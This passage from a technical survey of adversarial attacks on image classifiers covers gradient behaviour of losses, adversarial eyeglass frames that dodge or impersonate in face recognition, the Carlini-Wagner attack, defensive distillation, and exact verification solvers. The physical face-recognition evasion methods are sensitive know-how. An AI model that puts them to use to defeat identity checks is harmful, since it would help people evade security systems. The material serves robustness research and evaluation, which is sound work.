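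The two gradients also weight the classes differently. Because the entries add up to zero, the dodging direction is a sum of the directions that raise each wrong class relative to the true one, each weighted by that wrong class's probability. In the example, class 2 gets 0.114 of the total weight of 0.156, or 73%. Dodging with cross-entropy thus mostly raises the runner-up relative to the true class, even if another class would be easier to reach. Impersonation raises the target relative to every other class, weighted by how probable each of them is. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2020) examines the case where the network is very confident in one class other than the stated one. The sum then reduces to little more than the difference between the logit gradients of the leading class and the stated class.

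How much the fading matters depends on the update rule. In a linear classifier with only two classes, for example, dodging and impersonation follow the same straight line to the same place. Suppose the true class leads by 7, which gives it a probability of 0.999, and a full-strength step, with an entry of size 1, would reduce the lead by 0.1. Descent on the target-class loss then reaches the boundary between the classes after about 80 steps. Ascent on the true-class loss takes about 11,000, most of them near the start, where each step reduces the lead by only about 0.0001. Normalised steps would remove the difference, because the directions are identical.

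Normalising cannot help if the gradient is exactly zero. In the common 32-bit number format, a probability rounds to 1 once its class leads the others by about 17 logits. The true class's entry in the dodging gradient is then zero, and the remaining entries are tiny. Croce and Hein showed this on a published defence for CIFAR-10. When they ran 100 iterations of PGD on its cross-entropy loss, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. When they divided all the logits by a constant, which leaves every classification unchanged, the same attack estimated robustness much more accurately.

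In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) analyse these rounding errors separately for impersonation and dodging, before and after the attack succeeds. They show that before a dodging attack succeeds, the part of the gradient that closes the gap to the runner-up class is multiplied by one minus the true class's probability. As this factor shrinks, the rounding error grows relative to the gradient.

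### Convexity in a linear classifier

The size of the gradient affects how fast an attack moves, but whether it moves to the right place depends on the shape of the loss. In a linear classifier, impersonation is a convex problem and dodging is not. This difference follows from the gradients of the logits.

In a linear classifier, every logit changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the space of images. Call these rates $u_i$. The slope of the loss for class s along the line is the average of the rates, weighted by the current probabilities, minus the constant $u_s$. Differentiating once more gives the curvature:

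$$\sum_i p_i u_i^2 - \Big(\sum_i p_i u_i\Big)^2$$

This is the variance of the rates under the probabilities p. Because a variance is never negative, the loss that an impersonator minimises is convex, meaning that it curves upward or stays straight along every line.

A dodging attack minimises the negative of the same function, which is concave. This objective has no minimum inside the allowed region, so descent continues until it reaches the boundary. Under an L-infinity bound, the best point is at a corner, where every pixel is at one of its two limits. An image with 784 pixels has 2^784 corners, and descent from different starting points may end at different ones.

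A made-up classifier of one-pixel images, similar to the earlier one for dark, grey and light images, illustrates the problem. The pixel's value x can be between −0.4 and 0.4. Classes 1, 2 and 3 have scores of 1, 3x and −2x, and class 1 is the true class.

| x | Scores | Loss for class 1 | Loss for class 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 1, −1.2, 0.8 | 0.657 | 2.857 | class 1 |
| −0.081 | 1, −0.243, 0.162 | 0.543 | 1.786 | class 1 |
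| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.551 | 1.551 | class 1 |
| 0.4 | 1, 1.2, −0.8 | 0.870 | 0.670 | class 2 |

The loss for class 1 has a slope of $3p_2 - 2p_3$, which is zero where $3e^{3x} = 2e^{-2x}$, at x = ln(2/3)/5, or about −0.081. The loss rises on both sides of that point. A dodger who starts to the right of it and takes small steps moves right, and the answer changes to class 2 once x passes one third. A dodger who starts to the left moves to −0.4 and stops. The loss is higher there, but the answer is still class 1, because class 3 wins only when x is below −0.5. If the starting point is drawn uniformly from the allowed values, about 40% of dodging attempts fail, even though a solution exists.

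An attacker who aims at class 2 succeeds from every starting point. The slope of the loss for class 2 is $3p_2 - 2p_3 - 3$, which is always negative because $p_2$ is less than 1, so descent always moves right and ends at 0.4. An attacker who aims at class 3 fails from every starting point because no allowed value of x produces that answer. Because the loss is convex, descent finds the lowest target-class loss within the limits, but that loss is not always low enough to make the classifier choose the target class.

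For a linear classifier, the dodger could avoid the trap by taking each wrong class in turn and maximising its score minus the true class's score. Evaluators of neural networks applied this idea from 2019 onwards.

### The experiments on digital images

Sharif and colleagues attacked three networks. The largest, from Parkhi and colleagues, has 39 layers and recognises 2,622 celebrities. Sharif and colleagues also trained two smaller networks so that they could test the printed frames on people in the laboratory. One recognised five celebrities and five people from the laboratory, and the other recognised 140 celebrities and three of the authors. For both, they reused the first 37 layers of the large network and trained only the final layers, using about 40 images per person. The two smaller networks classified 97.43% and 96.75% of the test images correctly, respectively.

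In the digital experiments, the attacker could set pixel values directly. The eight settings differed in the attacker's goal, the network and the area of the image that could change. In each setting, Sharif and colleagues drew 20 people at random to play the attacker for the two larger networks, and used all ten people for the smallest. They attacked three images of each person and chose impersonation targets at random. They capped each run at 300 iterations because, in their experience, more brought diminishing returns.

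| Area and goal | 10 people | 143 people | 2,622 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole face, dodging | not tested | not tested | 100% |
| Whole face, impersonation | not tested | not tested | 100% |
| Frames only, dodging | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Frames only, impersonation | 100% | 100% | 91.67% |

When the attacks could alter the whole face, they changed its pixels by only 1.7 on average, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The basic formulas don't penalise large changes, but descent starts from a perturbation of zero. If misclassified images lie close to the original in the directions it follows, it can reach one while the perturbation is still small.

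The frames covered only about 6.5% of the image, or some 3,300 of its 50,176 pixels, but dodging still always worked. Impersonation ever failed only on the largest network, where its success rate of 91.67% corresponds to 55 of 60 attempts. Sharif and colleagues suggested that with so many classes, the regions classified as other people lie between some attackers and their targets, so the attacker has to cross several class boundaries.

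This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. The three networks differ in training and in the people they recognise, as well as in the number of classes. The five failures could also come from as few as two pairs of attacker and target, since all three images of a person shared one target. The frames may also have contained too few pixels to reach that target, descent may have stopped in a poor local minimum, or 300 iterations may have been too few. Impersonation on the same network always succeeded when the whole face could change, so a larger area was enough to overcome the obstacle, whatever it was.

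All the failures in these experiments were impersonations, although impersonation is the problem that has the guarantee in the linear case. For a neural network, neither problem is convex, and a dodger has 2,621 acceptable answers while an impersonator has one. The larger choice of answers seems to have mattered more here than the shape of the loss.

Dodging was also easier in a smaller experiment without gradients. Sharif and colleagues trained Face++, a commercial recognition service, on the images used for their ten-person network. The service returned only the three most probable names, with confidence scores. Randomly coloured frames were enough to dodge recognition on several images at the first attempt. Impersonation required a guided search over the colours. If the target was not among the three names, they first aimed the search at one of the names that did appear, in the hope that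 the target would enter the top three along the way. The search succeeded for all four pairs of people they tried, after an average of 25 to 134 queries, depending on the pair.

### From one image to a printed object

The whole-face perturbations would not work in the physical world. When Sharif and colleagues printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error per pixel was 22.9, more than ten times the average change the attack had made. Two photographs of the same person also differ in pose and expression, so a perturbation computed for one may not work on the other.

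For physical impersonation, they therefore solved a different problem:

$$\min_r\; \sum_{x \in X} \text{softmaxloss}(f(x+r),\, c_t) + \kappa_1\, TV(r) + \kappa_2\, NPS(r)$$

The sum runs over a set X of photographs of the attacker, and a single perturbation r has to work for all of them. TV stands for *total variation*, which is large when neighbouring pixels differ strongly, so minimising it produces smooth patches of colour that a camera can capture. NPS is a *non-printability score*, which is large when the perturbation contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight these two terms relative to the loss. For dodging, the loss term is the negative of the true class's loss, and the two penalties do not change.

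The printability score would make impersonation a non-convex problem even for a linear classifier. The score is zero at each printable colour and positive in between, so it has many separate minima.

Summing cross-entropy over images weights them in a way that suits impersonation better than dodging. Suppose the network gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on one photograph and 0.05 on another. In a dodging attack, the loss gradients with respect to the true-class logit have magnitudes of 0.01 and 0.95, so the photograph that already fools the network influences the next step far more than the one that does not. In an impersonation attack, the gradient with respect to the target's logit is larger for photographs on which the target's probability is still low, so the descent concentrates on the unsolved cases.

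### The trial with three people

Three of the authors wore the printed frames in front of a camera. Each attempted one dodging attack and one impersonation on each of the two smaller networks, with 30 to 50 photographs per attempt. They stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, kept a neutral expression and varied their pose slightly. The networks had correctly classified all photographs of them without the frames. The three authors are labeled A, B and C in the table. An impersonation counts in the last column only if the target's probability exceeded an acceptance threshold.

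| Network | Person | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.87% | 48.48% |
| 10 people | B | 97.22% | 88.00% | 75.00% |
| 10 people | C | 80.00% | 16.13% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.22% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dodging worked at least 80% of the time, but C reached that lowest rate only with larger frames. With ordinary frames, which covered 6% of the image, C failed to dodge the ten-person network in any photograph. Sharif and colleagues guessed that the network associated glasses with C, the only person who wore them in its training images. They used frames covering 10% of the image for both of C's attacks on that network.

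Impersonation either worked most of the time or about once in six attempts. The number of classes does not explain this, since each network had one hard target and two much easier ones. Sharif and colleagues supposed that some people are especially hard for certain others to impersonate, but six attacker-target pairs, photographed under one set of conditions, are too few to show how common hard pairs are. The researchers believed that refining the attacks would raise the success rates, and continued the work in *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018) and *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019).

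The operator of a recognition system can require a minimum probability before accepting an identification. Sharif and colleagues chose thresholds that balanced security and convenience on ordinary test images. For the ten-person network they set 0.85, which accepted 92.31% of genuine users and no false identifications. For the larger network they set 0.90, which accepted 92.01% of genuine users and 0.4% of false identifications. A threshold high enough to eliminate these would have accepted only 41.42% of genuine users.

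The thresholds stopped both of the weak impersonations and cut A's success on the ten-person network from 87.87% to 48.48%, but did not affect the two perfect ones. Without a threshold, a target-class loss below 0.69 is always enough for impersonation, but a threshold of 0.85 requires a loss below 0.16, and a threshold of 0.90 requires a loss below 0.11. The impersonation gradient is weakest at these low losses. In the two-class illustration above, descent needed about 80 steps to raise the target's probability from 0.001 to one half. From there, it would need about 64 more steps to reach 0.85, or about 100 more to reach 0.90.

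Dodging is easier if the system identifies no one when the highest probability is below a threshold. The dodger then doesn't have to make another class the most probable, because keeping every class's probability below the threshold is enough. Sharif and colleagues counted only outright misclassifications as successful dodging, so their success rates do not include this advantage.

### The cost of 300 iterations

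Sharif and colleagues kept the limit of 300 iterations for the physical attacks. With about 30 photographs in the sum, one iteration took about 52.72 seconds on a MacBook Pro, so a full run could take 4.39 hours and the trial's twelve attacks more than two days. Most of the time went into computing gradients through the network. Because the running time is proportional to the number of photographs, an attack on a single image would need less than two seconds per iteration and about nine minutes for 300. The long running time also kept the researchers from trying many values for the weights of the smoothness and printability terms.

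When the attacker uses cross-entropy to dodge, a fixed number of iterations has an advantage over a convergence test. If the true class has a probability of 0.999, a step that reduces its logit lead by 0.1 raises the loss by only about 0.0001. A rule that stops the run when the objective barely changes could therefore end it before the attack has made much progress. In impersonation, by contrast, the loss tends to level off only after the target class has most of the probability, unless the descent gets stuck earlier.

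The 300 iterations are specific to this set-up, which uses raw gradients, a sum over many photographs and two penalty terms. Kurakin and colleagues had used far fewer iterations, but their steps used only the gradient's sign and so did not shrink with its size.

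## 2016 to 2017: a better loss for reaching a chosen class

Sharif and colleagues (2016) used cross-entropy for both impersonation and dodging. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses for impersonation and got the best results with a difference between two logits. Their attack with this loss succeeded on every image they tried. It also worked on networks trained with defensive distillation, a defence that had stopped nearly all earlier attacks.

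Like Szegedy and colleagues, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that makes the classifier answer with the target class t, and replaced the condition on the answer with a function that descent can lower. Their function f is zero or negative exactly when the answer is t, and the attacker minimises

$$D(x, x+r) + c\, f(x+r)$$

D is the distance in a chosen norm. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied the distance by c, but here c multiplies the loss, so a small c favours small changes.

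### Easy, random and hard targets

Some classes are much closer to an image than others, so an attack's result depends on the target. Carlini and Wagner reported three cases. In the *average case*, they picked the target at random from the wrong classes. In the *best case*, they attacked every wrong class and kept the one that needed the smallest change, and in the *worst case* they kept the one that needed the largest.

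The best case amounts to dodging, because a dodger accepts any wrong class and would choose the nearest. Finding it among ten classes takes nine impersonation attacks, one for each wrong class. Carlini and Wagner described a single untargeted attack as faster but often less accurate. For ImageNet, they sampled 100 target classes instead of trying all 999. The nearest class may not be in the sample, so their best case can overstate the size of the smallest perturbation needed for dodging.

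### Seven candidate losses

In the table, $p_t$ and $z_t$ are the target's probability and logit, and $p_{\max}$ and $z_{\max}$ are the largest probability and logit among the other classes. The function softplus(u) = log(1 + e^u) is a smooth version of max(u, 0). The numbers are average L2 distances over 1,000 random MNIST attacks, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%. The averages exclude failed attacks, so a low distance with a low success rate is weak evidence that a loss works well.

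| Loss | Formula | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | $-\log p_t$, plus a constant | 2.46 | 4.35 | 7.76 |
| Probability gap | $\max(p_{\max} - p_t, 0)$ | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Smooth probability gap | softplus$(p_{\max} - p_t) - \log 2$ | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| Shortfall from one half | $\max(0.5 - p_t, 0)$ | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
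| Log-probability | misprinted, see below | 1.97 | 3.58 | 6.42 |
| Logit gap | $\max(z_{\max} - z_t, 0)$ | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| Smooth logit gap | softplus$(z_{\max} - z_t) - \log 2$ | 1.96 | 3.53 | 6.20 |

The logit gap gave the smallest perturbations of any loss that always succeeded. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its perturbations were 25% to 29% larger.

Carlini and Wagner's explanation is that the constant c stays the same throughout a run, so it cannot keep the loss and the distance in balance if the loss is much steeper at the end than at the start. They found that the target's logit rises almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial version. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, which is nearly flat at the start. They measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the adversarial one.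 A c large enough to get the image moving is far too large later, when the descent moves quickly towards the target and does little to limit the distance. When the loss was the shortfall of the target's probability from one half, the average c was a million.

This explanation fits the three losses that use probabilities directly well, and those are also the three that often failed. It fits cross-entropy less well, because the logarithm prevents the gradient from being small at the start. As the previous section showed, the impersonation gradient of cross-entropy is strongest when the target's probability is close to zero.

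The smooth logit gap is another reason for doubt, because it did almost as well as the plain logit gap even though, apart from the constant, it equals the cross-entropy for a target with only one rival. The larger perturbations from cross-entropy may therefore arise because it also lowers the logits of the other eight classes.

Misprints make the comparison harder to interpret. The printed cross-entropy formula has the wrong sign, and the log-probability formula, $-\log(2p_t - 2)$, takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. If Carlini and Wagner meant $-\log(2p_t)$, this loss differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, yet it performed nearly as well as the logit gap. The table is strong evidence against using raw probabilities but weaker evidence against cross-entropy.

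### The margin loss

For the final attack, Carlini and Wagner added a confidence parameter κ to the logit gap:

$$f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

In the earlier example, the network has logits of 4, 2 and 1, and the attacker wants class 3. The largest other logit is 4, so the loss is 4 − 1 = 3. Descent on this loss lowers the logit of class 1 and raises that of class 3 with equal weight. The logit of class 2 doesn't affect the loss unless it overtakes that of class 1, in which case it replaces it in the formula.

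Suppose the logits have become 1, 2 and 4, so the target leads by 2. With κ at 0, the loss is zero and has no gradient, so only the distance term acts, and it pulls the image back towards the original until the lead is almost gone. With κ at 5, the loss is −2 and continues to fall until the target leads by 5, or odds of about 148 to 1 over the runner-up. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 to find the smallest perturbations and larger values to find ones that transfer to other models.

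Stopping at zero also makes the result less sensitive to c. In the two-class example given for the L-BFGS attack, the target's logit trails by 4, each unit of movement closes the gap by 2, and the shortest successful perturbation has length 2. If the attacker minimises the squared distance plus c times the margin loss, every c from 2 upwards gives exactly that length. With cross-entropy, only c = 4 does. Raising c to 40 increases the length to about 3.2, because cross-entropy keeps falling beyond the boundary.

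### Pixel range, search for c and iteration budget

Pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. Projection, which clips them after every step, can disrupt optimisers that use information from earlier steps, because it changes the image without updating that information. If the clipping is done inside the objective instead, a pixel far past the limit has a gradient of zero and may never return to the allowed range.

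Carlini and Wagner therefore introduced a new variable w for each pixel and set the pixel's value to

$$x_i + r_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh(w_i) + 1\right)$$

Setting each pixel to (tanh(w) + 1)/2 keeps it between 0 and 1 for any w. For example, a w of 0 gives 0.5, a w of 1 gives 0.88 and a w of −3 gives 0.002. The attacker can therefore run any optimiser on w without constraints. The benefit is mainly convenience, because projection gave a slightly smaller average-case distance with the logit gap, at 3.41 compared with 3.47 for the change of variables. Clipping inside the objective gave 4.11.

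The L2 attack minimises the squared distance plus c times the margin loss. On MNIST, it rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1, and always succeeded when c was above 1, but with larger perturbations than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used a form of binary search to find the smallest c that worked, repeatedly narrowing the range between values that failed and values that succeeded. In 70% of cases, the perturbation at that c was within 5% of the smallest they found at any c.

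For each c, the attack runs Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step for each variable to its recent gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum reached equally good solutions but took longer. The attack can also start from several random points near the original image to reduce the risk of stopping in a poor local minimum.

To compare losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 iterations each, or 200,000 steps for one image and one target. Kurakin and colleagues had used only 20 steps for a bound of 16 grey levels. Their attack only had to find some misclassified image within a fixed bound, whereas Carlini and Wagner wanted the smallest possible change. Much of the extra computation brought only small improvements, since Adam came within 5% of the optimum in 1,000 iterations in 92% of cases.

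Even so, no attack took more than a few minutes per image. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* notes that users can save time by fixing c instead of searching for it.

### How much more impersonation costs

Carlini and Wagner built two more attacks from the same parts. One minimises the *L0 norm*, the number of changed pixels. It runs the L2 attack, freezes the pixel whose change contributed least, and repeats this until the L2 attack fails on the remaining pixels.

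The other attack minimises the L-infinity norm, which depends only on the most-changed pixel. Plain gradient descent may therefore shrink the change to one pixel while enlarging the change to another, then do the reverse. To avoid this, the attack penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by 10% after each round in which all changes stay below it.

All three attacks succeeded on every image. The table gives the average perturbation sizes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

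| Images and norm | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST, L-infinity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| MNIST, L0 | 8.5 pixels | 16 pixels | 33 pixels |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 5.9 pixels | 13 pixels | 24 pixels |
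| ImageNet, L0 | 48 pixels | 410 pixels | 5,200 pixels |

(The MNIST distances are smaller than in the comparison of losses. Carlini and Wagner do not explain why, but the earlier figures may be squared distances. If so, the disadvantage of cross-entropy shrinks to about 12% to 13%.)

Under the L2 norm, reaching a random class took a perturbation about 1.3 times as large as reaching the nearest one on MNIST, about 2 times as large on CIFAR-10, and about 3 times as large on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 ratio is probably too high, because the network already misclassified about a fifth of the images, and these needed no change to reach the nearest class. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes as the other two datasets, but this may only partly explain its higher ratio, because its network and images also differ in other ways.

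The gap between easy and hard targets also depends on the norm. On ImageNet, the hardest targets required about 100 times as many changed pixels as the easiest, but an L-infinity distance only 2.5 times as large.

The ImageNet perturbations are so small that rounding matters. An L2 distance of 0.96, spread evenly over the 268,203 numbers in an image, changes each number by less than half a grey level. Carlini and Wagner rounded every result to whole grey levels. When rounding made an attack fail, they adjusted single pixels until it worked again.

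The gain over earlier attacks depended on the norm. Under L0, the earlier attack was too slow to run on ImageNet, and on MNIST it changed at least 17 pixels on average in the best case, twice as many as the new attack. Under L2, DeepFool's dodging perturbations averaged 2.11 on MNIST, 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.91 on ImageNet, between 1.6 and 5 times the new attack's best-case distances. Under L-infinity, the iterative sign method came close to the new attack on the two smaller datasets. Its best-case perturbations on CIFAR-10 were smaller, at 0.0078 against 0.0092, despite Carlini and Wagner's claim that their attacks were never worse. A single sign step, whatever its size, reached a random target class on only 42% of MNIST images and 2% of ImageNet images.

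### Defensive distillation

*Distillation* means training one network on the outputs of another. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues turned it into a defence in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). They used a softmax with a *temperature* T, which divides every logit:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature T brings the probabilities closer together. The developer trains a network at a high T, records its probabilities for the training images, and trains a second network of the same design on those probabilities at the same T. The developer then sets T to 1 when using the second network.

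Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with an impersonation attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, altering at most 112 of an image's values. With T at 100, the attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Distillation reduced the gradients by factors of up to 10^30, which they took as a sign that the network had become less sensitive to changes in the image.

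Carlini and Wagner found a different reason why attacks fail on distilled networks. A network trained at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times as large, to make up for the division by T. In their tests, the absolute values of the logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. The logits stay large when T returns to 1. Logits of 4, 2 and 1, for example, would become 400, 200 and 100, and the second class's probability would be about 10^−87, which rounds to zero in the 32-bit format. The gradients of the probabilities also round to zero, so attacks that use them make no progress.

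In theory, cross-entropy for a target class still has a strong gradient here, but rounding erases it when software computes the probability first and then takes its logarithm. This may be why the L-BFGS attack failed. Carlini and Wagner fixed that attack either by switching to the logit gap or by dividing the logits by T again. Dividing by T did not fix the fast gradient sign method, and they could not explain why.

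Their own attacks, which use logits, succeeded on every image in all three norms. Distillation raised the average-case L2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. They concluded that distillation adds almost no robustness. That is a little strong for CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled. Still, a distance of 0.60 spread evenly over the image would change each colour value by less than three levels on the 0 to 255 scale.

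They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. As the temperature rose, the older pixel-changing attack failed more often, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the distance that the L2 attack needed stayed about the same (correlation −0.05). The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* accordingly counts the defence as gradient masking.

In a second test, Carlini and Wagner attacked a distilled network without using its gradients. They computed adversarial MNIST images on an undefended network, with increasing values of κ, and showed them to other networks. With κ at 20, nearly all of the images fooled a second undefended network. Fooling a distilled network at the same rate required a κ of 40.

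### The margin loss in 2025 and 2026

Carlini and Wagner designed the loss for impersonation, but attackers can adapt it to dodging by minimising the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) describes a dodging form as widely used and attributes its use to the vanishing gradient of cross-entropy. This margin loss avoids that problem because its gradient with respect to the logits does not shrink, even when the network is almost certain of the true class.

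*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) lists the difference of logits among the popular losses for attacks, along with a variant called the *difference of logits ratio*. The variant divides the difference by another gap between logits, so multiplying all the logits by the same positive number does not change the loss. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests robustness with both this ratio and cross-entropy.

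The original attack has held up less well than its loss, at least when computation is limited. *AttackBench* allows each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, a limit that covers both the search for c and all the iterations. Within that limit, two libraries' L-infinity versions were among the worst performers on CIFAR-10, with a success rate of 86.2%. Some implementations also waste passes by computing the gradients of the two logits separately.

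Researchers still use the L2 version as a test. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) applies it to a medical-imaging model. *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) reports that a detector sensitive to added noise works less well on images the attack produces, because the perturbations tend to follow the edges of objects.

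Zhang and colleagues report the accuracy of four undefended and 32 defended networks under PGD and under an attack they label CW, after Carlini and Wagner. The 28 defended networks that had not been trained on the one-step sign method were all less accurate under CW than under PGD, by 0.8 to 4.5 percentage points. The four trained on that method had almost no accuracy under either attack.

*Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) reports a larger failure of cross-entropy. The researchers attacked two-class models with a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. At the largest bound, each pixel could take any value, so the attacker could in principle replace the image with one from the other class. Even then, with extensive tuning, the attack with cross-entropy could not reduce one model's accuracy to zero. They switched to the difference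 of logits ratio without its denominator, which for two classes is the plain logit difference.

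## 2017 to 2021: why descent works without convexity, and where it fails

Gradient attacks on neural networks worked from the start, although nobody could guarantee that descent would find the best allowed image. From 2017, researchers measured how close descent comes to that image and looked for classifiers on which it fails.

The lack of convexity comes from the network, since cross-entropy is a convex function of the logits. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (You and Lee, 2025) proves that cross-entropy also curves only gently. When the logits change, the loss can exceed its linear approximation by at most a quarter of the squared length of the change. For example, if the logits go from 4, 2 and 1 to 1, 2 and 4, the linear approximation predicts that the loss for class 1 rises from 0.17 to 0.76. The upper limit is 5.26, and the actual loss is 3.17.

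But the logits are a complicated function of the pixels. Many networks are built from *ReLUs*, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. While no ReLU switches between these two states, the logits are linear in the pixels and the attack is the same as on a linear classifier. Each switch changes their slopes. A network with n ReLUs has up to 2^n combinations of states, each with its own linear formula.

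### PGD from 100,000 starting points

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) studied the shape of the loss around individual images. Their version of PGD first changes each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, then proceeds like the basic iterative method.

For adversarial training on CIFAR-10, Madry et al. set ε to 8 pixel levels and took seven steps of 2 levels each. Seven steps can move a pixel by at most 14 levels, slightly less than the 16 between its lower and upper limits. For their hardest test, they took 20 steps.

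"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" (Madry et al., 2017) ran PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with and without adversarial training, from many random points around the same image. In plots of 20 runs per image, the loss rose quickly and levelled off after a few iterations. The paper also ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of five test images. The final losses for each image were close together, with no outliers, and were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

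The runs ended about as far apart as random points in the allowed region. The angles between their end points were close to 90 degrees, which is typical of unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some of the perturbations even pointed against the gradient at the original image, so a single step along that gradient could not have found them.

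The surface appears to have many separate maxima of nearly equal height. The lack of a convexity guarantee does little harm here, because it hardly matters which maximum an attack reaches.

The experiment does not show that these maxima are the highest within the bound. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist, but conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much better ones than PGD does. If a higher maximum attracted one run in 30,000, then 100,000 runs would find it with a probability of about 96%. But even a wide region can attract almost no random starts. On MNIST, a box half as wide as the allowed region in every pixel takes up only 1/2^784 of that region's volume. The study also maximised the true-class loss throughout, so its results concern dodging and need not hold for impersonation.

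Attack runs that reach similar losses can also differ in whether they succeed. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained MNIST network with ε at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. One run of 40 steps per image left an accuracy of 93.2%, and 20 runs per image reduced it to 90.4%, so for nearly 3% of the images, one run failed but further runs succeeded. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) also reports that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially on models trained for robustness.

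### Comparing descent with exact solvers

To measure how far descent falls short, researchers needed a method that always finds the optimum. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues showed that checking a ReLU network for adversarial images is *NP-complete*. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, here by running the image through the network, but no known algorithm finds a solution quickly for every network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The result concerns the worst case, so descent can still succeed on nearly all the networks that people train.

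Katz and colleagues also built a solver, presented in *Reluplex* (2017), and tested it on networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system. The solver extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for systems of linear constraints. It lets a ReLU's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input and corrects the inconsistencies as it runs. Sometimes it has to split a ReLU into its two states and examine both, but often it does not, as *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains. The solver either returns an adversarial image within a given distance or proves that none exists.

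Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, used the solver to check the attack by Carlini and Wagner. They trained an MNIST network with 24 neurons per layer and fewer than 100 hidden neurons in total, which classified 97% of images correctly. For each of ten images and each of the nine wrong classes, they ran the attack, then used the solver to search for an image closer to the original that the network still assigned to the target class. They repeated this in a binary search until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001. They did the same for an adversarially trained version of the network.

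| Network and norm | Finished searches | Average distance, attack | Average distance, solver | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, L-infinity | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Undefended, L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The averages cover only searches that finished before a time limit. Most searches on the undefended network did not finish, and those that did were probably not typical. Under the L-infinity norm, the attack's average distance was 0.042 in the finished searches and 0.063 over all 90. Only six L1 searches finished, which is too few to support any conclusion.

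In many cases, the closest adversarial image had 30% or 40% less distortion than the one the attack found. Carlini and colleagues found that the most extreme gaps arose because descent first moved away from the best solution and ended in a local minimum. When they began with a small step from the original image towards the best solution, descent reached it. Random first steps made little difference. An attacker doesn't know the right direction in advance, so restarts would not reliably close these gaps.

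Carlini and colleagues still saw the average gap as support for the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues. The gap matters more to an evaluator with a fixed bound, who may count an image as robust because the attack narrowly missed a solution within that bound.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured how often this happens. They translated the network into linear constraints plus one variable a per ReLU, which must be 0 or 1. If the ReLU's input s lies between a negative number l and a positive number h, its output v has to satisfy

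$$v \ge 0, \quad v \ge s, \quad v \le h\,a, \quad v \le s - l(1 - a)$$

When a is 0, the first and third constraints force v to be 0. When a is 1, the second and fourth force v to equal s. A problem of this form is a *mixed-integer linear program*, and general-purpose software can solve it by working through the possible values of the integer variables.

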